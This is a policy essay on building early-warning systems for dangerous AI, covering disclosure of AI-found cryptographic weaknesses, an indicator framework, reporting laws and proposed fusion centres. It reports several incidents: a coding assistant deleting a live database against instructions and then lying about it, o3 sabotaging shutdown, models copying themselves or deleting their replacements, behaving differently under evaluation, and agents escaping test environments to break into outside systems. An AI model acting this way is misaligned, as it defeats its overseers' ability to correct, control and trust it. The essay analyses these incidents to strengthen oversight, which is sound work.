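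On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. It said that researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models "in recent months", had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had "promptly" told the US government. The companies withheld the exact dates, so outsiders cannot calculate how soon they told the government. VandeHei reports that the private conversations began in the summer and that Google was also involved, to a lesser extent.

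According to VandeHei, the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. He could not establish whether all the companies paused. The request has no Cold War counterpart, since analysts who warned of a Soviet build-up could not ask the Soviet general staff to stop it.

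Outsiders had some public evidence that this might be coming. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers had found using Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for signing messages. The other worked against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, but they showed that a model could help with original codebreaking research.

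On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) adds that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Outside mathematicians learned what the model could do by reading the results, so they had no lead time, although they also had nothing to defend against.

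In December, three US agencies said in a statement published by the NSA that frontier models could now solve previously unsolved problems in mathematics, and that this had "real implications" for cryptography. An analyst who had put the July and October results together could have told banks in the autumn that their encryption might not last as long as they thought. The evidence would have been only suggestive, since mathematicians have long solved hard problems without breaking RSA. But the recommended precaution was to move faster to the new standards, which most organizations had already agreed to adopt eventually.

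### A week of warnings

The public learned about the weaknesses in stages, through a series of statements by different bodies:

| Date | Who | Main message |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November | Anthropic | Unreleased models found a theoretical attack on the new post-quantum standards |
| 2 December | NSA | Operators of the most sensitive US networks should "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography |
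| 2 December | NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office | AI companies have disclosed discoveries that affect some current cryptography, but there is no "immediate and widespread threat" |
| 2 December | Eight technology companies | They support the faster move |
| 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | The discovery is new and valid, and separate from Anthropic's published research |
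| 3 December | NIST | It remains confident in the post-quantum standards, and organizations should move faster |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | Their researchers found the weaknesses, which are not an immediate threat to the public |

These messages are consistent when read carefully. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), former NSA official Rob Joyce described the matter as a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency, which is almost exactly the distinction between strategic and tactical warning. Similarly, the experts consulted for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

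Many people did not read them that way. Bitcoin fell sharply and shares in cybersecurity companies soared. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that by Saturday a US official felt the need to say, "People don't need to hoard food. The world is not ending."

Part of the confusion came from bad luck or bad coordination. Anthropic's paper of 30 November concerned weaknesses in the new standards, and two days later the NSA urged everyone to adopt those standards faster. The agency was responding to a different discovery, about older algorithms, but did not say so. Even a specialist news site linked the two, with Otto (2026) writing in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the agency's push followed Anthropic's disclosures about the new standards. The British agency's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists only on Thursday that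 the two discoveries were "not in the same ballpark", as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

The other cause was secrecy. No official statement named the affected algorithms, so experts guessed. Soghoian records that the chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that the government or the AI companies had briefed, advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography were both affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied which algorithms the NSA told operators to remove in its guidance. He inferred that the discovery might be an attack on common elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer.

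If Valsorda is right, the guidance partly revealed what the agencies were trying to hide. This problem has no neat solution, because defenders need to know which protections to change, and attackers can use the same information to decide where to start.

### What defenders did with the time

In its guidance, the NSA told operators to list where they used vulnerable cryptography, find equipment they could not update, and move web connections to newer settings. It also suggested longer RSA keys as a stopgap for systems that could not yet change (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Britain kept its timetable, which gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic.

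Accounts of the American deadlines differ. Otto writes that an executive order in June moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin write that the order gave agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Either way, the response takes years, so the months between the private reports and the public warning were a small part of it.

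The months between the summer and December still mattered. The NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, so anything sensitive sent over a vulnerable system in that period may become readable if the attack becomes practical. Some organizations also bought equipment in those months that they will now have to replace early.

The case for silence is that rivals benefit from knowing that something is possible, as the Soviet bomb programme and DeepSeek did. Since December, every foreign laboratory has known that some of today's cryptography has a weakness that an AI model can find. The government had to weigh this benefit to rivals against the harm of letting everyone else carry on unaware of the weakness.

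An earlier general warning would probably still have been worthwhile. Officials could have pressed companies to move faster by citing the July results, which were already public, without revealing that anyone had found anything else. Instead, by VandeHei's account, the NSA eventually issued its warning sooner than even the companies had expected, which may explain why so few people were ready to answer questions about it.

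Soghoian raises the possibility that the NSA had found the same weaknesses years ago and kept quiet in order to exploit them. Only people with access to classified information could know whether it had. Whitehouse called the discovery new, which is some evidence that it had not, though he had learned of the discovery from the Americans. If the NSA had found the weaknesses, the government would have known about them long before the companies did, and the rushed migration could have been avoided.

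Whether or not the suspicion is justified, the NSA has a conflict of interest. VandeHei describes it as the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the top models and handle a crisis in encryption. It also has the most to gain from other people's weak encryption. The old Watch Committee had many faults, but it had no reason to want a Soviet attack kept secret.

### What depends on the companies

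In each case, developers found the capability by using or testing their own models. No public account credits an intelligence agency, a satellite or an indicator list with finding any of these capabilities first. This supports Sarma and colleagues' view that developers are best placed to see rapid gains. It also means that the agencies contributed mainly afterwards, by judging how serious a discovery was and telling people who could act on it.

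Disclosure also worked, in that officials heard about the hacking ability and the cryptographic weaknesses before the public did. Companies apparently did not conclude from the June order that briefing the government invites a shutdown, since Anthropic and its competitors were sharing their cryptographic findings around that time or soon after. But a company can have several reasons to tell the government about a discovery, and not all of them will last. Anthropic's warning about Mythos also advertised how capable the model was. Reporting a weakness in somebody else's cryptography is easier than reporting that your own model has deceived you or escaped its test environment.

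The good record may also be misleading. Suppose that companies find ten dangerous abilities in a year, report four to the government and keep quiet about six. Outsiders would see only the four reported discoveries and might conclude that voluntary disclosure was perfectly reliable. The other six would stay hidden until somebody misused the model or an employee talked. Secret successes distort the count in the other direction. If the NSA really has held back several models, the system may have worked in some cases the public has never heard about.

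Few cases are known, and most involve Anthropic. The accounts of them come largely from the companies and officials concerned, who all have reasons to describe their own conduct as prompt and responsible. Some of the most important dates are missing, including when the companies found the cryptographic weaknesses. Even the basic chronology may change as people disclose more.

None of this would help if the developer were foreign. Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out in their joint statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". If a Chinese company finds the same weaknesses, it may well brief its own government, but nobody will call the bank chiefs to the Treasury.

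## Attempts to write an AI version of the method

Officials learned about Mythos and the cryptographic weaknesses because the companies chose to tell them. Several proposals from 2026 would make such warnings more reliable. One would rewrite the indicator list for AI systems, and the others would mostly rebuild the committees that used to read such lists. Governments have also begun to ask developers directly for some of the information that a Cold War intelligence service would have had to steal.

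### The Institute for Security and Technology's framework

The most complete attempt is a report by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. They drew mainly on four closed-door meetings between April and October 2025 with people from frontier developers, safety organizations and universities. They also interviewed researchers and ran two tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis. The exercises suggested that policymakers had little idea what losing control of an AI system might involve.

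The IST group worked from expert opinion, laboratory results and a few minor accidents. Grabo's colleagues had stronger evidence, because they could study how the Soviet army had invaded Czechoslovakia.

The framework applies Grabo's distinction between indicators and indications to the behaviour of AI systems. Its seven indicators are scheming (secretly pursuing goals the developer did not intend), manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorized acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralization (learning a goal that works in training but is wrong elsewhere) and gradual drift away from safe behaviour.

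Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that all seven indicators have already occurred somewhere. But they file none of the eleven sets of findings they describe under unauthorized acquisition of resources, which may be the indicator closest to an actual escape. OpenAI's agents provided a clear example in the summer of 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face. The list had included this kind of behaviour months earlier, which is a point in its favour.

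The framework also has six warning levels:

| Level | Name | What analysts would see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | No indications anywhere, even in research |
| 1 | Low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that agree on one indicator |
| 3 | High | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern, or two or more indicators together |
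| 4 | Severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Emergency | Controls have failed, corrections do not work and harm is occurring at scale |

### Time left, or damage so far?

The levels are based on where incidents have happened, how often and how badly, but not on how soon the situation might escalate. The world could stay at Level 2 for ten years or reach Level 5 in a week, and officials could not tell which to expect from the level alone.

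Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite Britain's terrorism threat levels and the World Health Organization's pandemic phases as models. The British levels are forecasts of how likely an attack is. The IST levels are more like the pandemic phases, which rise as a virus spreads. Epidemiologists can forecast from a count of infections because they can estimate how quickly infections double, but nobody has a comparable figure for deceptive AI.

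The group concedes that the systems may already be deployed at scale by Level 4, and that people may not have time to contain them at the highest levels. A useful warning would therefore have to come before Level 4. Levels 0 and 1 have already passed, since the report describes incidents in real use, so the warning would have to come at Level 2 or 3.

Even there, analysts could easily disagree about the current level. In one of the report's cases, from 2025, an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database after being told to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could undo the deletion. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count this as deception, self-preservation and scheming. Those three indicators, together with concealment and measurable harm, meet three of the four conditions for Level 4. But the case was also an isolated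 incident, which belongs at Level 2. The report does not make clear whether Level 4 requires all of its conditions or only some, and the group takes no position on the level in February 2026.

Some of the evidence also has little diagnostic value. The report treats insecure code as a sign of goal misgeneralization, citing a study that found flaws in about 12% of 7,700 AI-generated files. Human programmers write insecure code too, and there is no obvious reason why coding mistakes would be much more common in a system about to escape control. If such mistakes count as incidents, then incidents are already widespread, which puts Level 4 even closer.

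Level 1 covers controlled tests and Level 2 covers real use, but the incidents of 2026 exposed another problem, which is that some tests have affected real systems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission. These cases are Level 1 if classified by where the model was running, but at least Level 2 if classified by where the intrusion happened. The second rule seems better, because an intrusion matters just as much to the affected organization when the model was being tested.

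Attaching a response and an estimated lead time to each level could fix all these problems. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues want the levels to trigger agreed responses but leave the details to later publications. They also do not say who would declare a change of level or whom that person would tell. Until somebody has that job, the framework can sort evidence but cannot by itself produce a warning in Grabo's sense.

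### The AI system as the actor being watched

The IST framework replaces the government, the actor in the original method, with the AI system. This solves the problem of finding a hostile decision but creates some new problems.

First, the evidence doesn't come from a single actor. The evidence on resisting shutdown comes mainly from OpenAI's o3, the evidence on protecting goals comes partly from Claude 3 Opus, and one example of goal misgeneralization comes from a small program that learned to play a video game. Combining these into one warning level is a little like combining Poland's call-up of reservists with China's fuel deliveries and concluding that some country is about to attack. The combined evidence can still show that a tendency is common. In one experiment, models from several developers occasionally tried to copy themselves or delete their replacements. That supports a general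 warning about how such systems are built, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a particular model is becoming dangerous.

Second, the system may detect that it is being watched. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that models behaved covertly less often when they were aware of being evaluated than when they were not. After India learned what American satellites could see, it took more than two years to hide its nuclear test preparations better, whereas a model can change its behaviour within a single conversation.

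A test's result can also depend on how researchers set it up. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, found that o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions that shutdown took priority reduced sabotage, though not to zero for every model. An analyst who saw only the first result would have been more alarmed than one who saw both.

The indicators also mostly describe what a system tends to do, which is roughly what Grabo meant by intention. They cover capability less until Level 4, which includes the capacity to operate outside intended limits. Capability matters because a very capable system might need to misbehave only once to escape human control, whereas a weak chatbot could not escape even if it lied constantly. A better framework would track both, including whether a model that resists shutdown could also copy itself to an outside server and pay for its own computing.

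### Indicators tied to responses

Unlike the IST framework, Rosen and Covino's memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) proposes measurable signs that AI is nearing a dangerous threshold, each with a planned response. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence would define the signs with government testers and the National Cyber Director, and the National Security Council would help attach a response to each.

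Deciding on responses beforehand departs from Cold War practice, in which the agencies reported that danger was growing and left leaders to decide what to do. In 1973 Israel's leaders received warnings but were reluctant to mobilize, partly because of the cost. Officials who had already agreed to speed up software repairs after a certain test result would have less to argue about.

But the memo names no indicators. *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks*, the Federation of American Scientists' (2026) summary of a roundtable with about 80 participants, suggests some, including the ability to automate research and to work independently for long periods. These are more useful than general test scores, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as automating research. The dispute over whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold shows how hard that is.

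The responses also have to fit the time available. Rosen and Covino give two examples, stronger export controls and more investment in automated defences. Export controls don't affect chips a rival has already installed, so they may take a year or more to matter. If the indicator is a test result from a finished Chinese model, the controls would come too late to affect that model. They would suit an earlier, vaguer indicator, such as a rival's plans for new data centres. A late but clear indicator should trigger a fast response, such as an order to install software updates within days.

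The memo places the indicator framework under adversaries' AI and deals with American companies separately. For the companies, it proposes making the intelligence director's office a "fusion point" that combines classified reports with what the testers learn from developers. This division is sensible because the two problems need different sources, but the indicators might not cover a capability like Mythos, which first appeared in the United States.

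### A weekly council and a fusion centre

Easterly's weekly council looks more like the old Watch Committee than any other AI proposal does. In her Oman Observer article, she proposes that technical leaders from the frontier companies meet with senior intelligence and security officials to review incidents, near misses and newly discovered capabilities, including foreign ones. They would ask what the "most dangerous plausible story" behind these signals was, and what to do if it were true. They would then produce a classified assessment of the evidence for and against each scenario and the main gaps in their knowledge.

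Easterly's question resembles Patton's working hypothesis that the Soviets were looking for a good moment to start a war. It guards against complacency but carries the same risk of false alarms, because clever people can nearly always imagine a dangerous scenario. It would help to have the evidence against each scenario and an estimate of its likelihood, which Easterly does not ask for.

Easterly drops the indicator list. This may matter little, since Grabo herself trusted the chronology more than the list, and a weekly review of odd events is close to a chronology. The council would also be quick to create. Easterly says it needs no new agency or law, and she points to the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which CISA shared threat information with competing companies while she ran the agency.

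The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI took days to trace to its own agents, is a good test of the idea. A council that heard from both companies might have connected their reports within a week. But Hugging Face is not a frontier developer, so it might not have been included. The council would need a way to hear from victims as well as developers.

Hersman proposes a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center with its own secure offices and computers. It would start with biological threats. Companies would report suspicious users, dangerous requests and findings about their models' capabilities. Intelligence agencies would share what they knew about people seeking weapons, and the centre's staff would test models using classified knowledge of real threats.

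Her proposal requires less change to the Cold War method than the others do, because it again deals with a human adversary who has to prepare. A group that wants a biological weapon must find a pathogen, equipment and skilled people, whether or not an AI model helps.

The two kinds of evidence could also be much more useful together than separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds that a certain person is building a biological weapon are 1 to 100,000. The developer sees the person ask questions that are 100 times as likely to come from a weapon-maker as from anyone else, so the odds become 1 to 1,000. An intelligence agency separately sees the person buy equipment, and that purchase is also 100 times as likely from a weapon-maker. If the two signs are independent, the combined odds are 1 to 10. Neither organization would have had much reason to act on its own evidence, but most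 governments would investigate a one-in-eleven chance that someone is building such a weapon.

This would give good warning of misuse. It would give less warning of a sudden improvement in a model, unless the developer chose to report it, and little warning of a system that misbehaved without any human planning it.

### Why domestic companies are hard for intelligence agencies

American intelligence agencies cannot collect information on a company in San Francisco as freely as on a laboratory in Beijing. Executive Order 12333, which has governed their work since 1981, limits what they may collect about "US persons", and a company incorporated in the United States normally counts as one. To tap its telephones, investigators would generally need a court to find probable cause that it was involved in a crime or acting for a foreign power, and building a very capable model is neither a crime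 nor work for a foreign power.

A company that wants to cooperate also faces legal obstacles. Hersman explains that export and non-proliferation laws restrict sharing information that could help someone build a weapon. A developer that discovers its model can design a pathogen could face civil or even criminal penalties for sending the details to the wrong person, so saying nothing may be safer. Pooling information may also raise suspicions of collusion under antitrust law. Security clearances are slow to obtain and mostly limited to citizens, and the companies employ many foreigners.

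Developers may also not trust the government enough to report dangerous findings. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, reports that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a term it had previously used only for companies tied to foreign adversaries. On 27 August a federal court ruled this unlawful retaliation for the company's refusal to let its models be used in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, argue that after the government's treatment of Mythos, a developer that found dangerous biological abilities in its next model might hesitate to report them. The cryptography disclosures later that year are some evidence against this, but they concerned a weakness in other people's products.

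Hersman's remedy is a firewall that would bar the government from punishing companies on the basis of what they tell the centre. A safe harbour would protect companies that report in good faith, much as a 2015 law does for cybersecurity. Companies would send their data to the centre rather than to each other, which should reduce the antitrust risk.

The firewall conflicts with Rosen and Covino's idea of set responses. If a company's report automatically led to restrictions on its own model, the company would have a strong reason not to report. But if the firewall forbade any such restriction, officials could learn that a model was dangerous and be unable to stop its release. The solution is probably for reports to trigger automatic instructions to defenders, such as telling hospitals to update their software or health agencies to stockpile protective equipment. Restrictions on the model would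 then have to rest on evidence the company was legally required to provide.

### Asking instead of spying

Laws and agreements can bring in facts that intelligence agencies could otherwise get only from spies or leaks. Two laws and two voluntary arrangements now cover frontier developers in some way:

| Measure | Binding? | Who is told | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | European Commission | Within two weeks of a model crossing the computing threshold, or of the developer knowing that it will |
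| California's SB 53 | Yes | The state's emergency office and the public | Usually every three months for risks from internal use; by release for the public report |
| US executive order, June 2026 | No | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before selected partners get the model |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | No | The company's own board | No date set for findings |

The EU's rule comes closest to early warning of mobilization. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of using more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a general-purpose model. A developer with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would do 4 × 10^19 a second in total and cross the threshold in 250,000 seconds, or about three days. Even if the developer then waited the full two weeks, the Commission would hear on about the seventeenth day, ten weeks before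 the end of a three-month training run.

No satellite could provide this notice, but nearly every frontier model now crosses the threshold, so as a sign of danger it has as little diagnostic value as the new data centre in the earlier example. It would be more useful as a signal for testers to start asking to see the model at set points during the run. The Act mainly covers models that companies offer in Europe, so it may not cover a model that a developer keeps for its own research. There is also no guarantee that the US government would learn what EU officials knew.

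SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers must publish a report on each new model by the day they release it, which gives no lead time. The law's most valuable provision requires companies with annual revenue above $500 million to regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the *internal* use of their models. Of the four measures, only this one requires a company to tell a government about models it may never release.

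The interval between reports is the weak point. If a company reports every thirteen weeks and uses a model internally for six weeks before release, the chance that a report falls within those six weeks is 6 in 13, or 46%. More often than not, the state would not learn of the model until its release. Requiring a report whenever a company began using a clearly stronger model would fix this with little added burden.

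Large developers also have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if a life is in immediate danger. But a loss of control counts only if it caused death or injury. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI may not have had to report it on that ground. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developers, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. Pillsbury (2026), another law firm, notes that a draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws. If SB 53 were among them, the duty to report on internal use would be suspended too.

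As written, the June order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is somewhat better than a 30-day review before public release, because the 30 days run up to the release to "trusted partners", which may come well before general release. If Anthropic had followed this procedure with Mythos Preview, and the partners had first received it on 7 April, officials could have had access from 8 March, 93 days before the company launched a model of the same class for everyone. Developers can also ask whether a model still under development is likely to qualify, so the first conversation could happen weeks earlier.

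However, 30 days is the maximum, and the order sets no minimum. Easterly (2026) wrote in *Trump Is Finally Facing Reality on A.I* that an earlier draft, which the president abandoned hours before he was due to sign it, had a longer review. The order also covers only cyber abilities. The director of the NSA uses classified tests to decide which models qualify, so a model with ordinary hacking skills but alarming biology skills would not qualify. This gap is serious because vaccines and stockpiles take much longer to prepare than software repairs, as Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out. The 30-day period also never begins if a company doesn't release its model to anyone.

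The order is voluntary, but Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) suggests that companies could come to feel bound by its procedures. If they do, outsiders will struggle to tell. In September a coalition of advocacy groups complained that the process was confidential and asked the president to publish the framework, according to ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

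The White House Accord, which six companies signed on 29 September, is broader in subject. Mascellino lists four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. Monitoring during training could produce the early evidence a warning service would want, but these terms don't require anyone to share it with the government.

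According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The Director of National Intelligence, the official Rosen and Covino wanted at the centre of AI warning, chairs the task force that negotiated these dates, but the Accord gives him no right to see what the auditors find. Adding a sentence that requires auditors to send him any finding of a dangerous new capability within a few days would do more for warning than most of the existing text.

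Any such duty would depend on companies reporting honestly what they had found. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan, Michaels and Withers expected voluntary sharing to become inadequate as companies had more to lose from openness, and wanted officials to prepare a plan for compulsory sharing and testing. They also asked Congress to protect employees who report dangers, as SB 53 already does for some workers in California. Such an employee is the closest legal equivalent to an agent inside the general staff, and might be the only source on a model the company had chosen not to mention.
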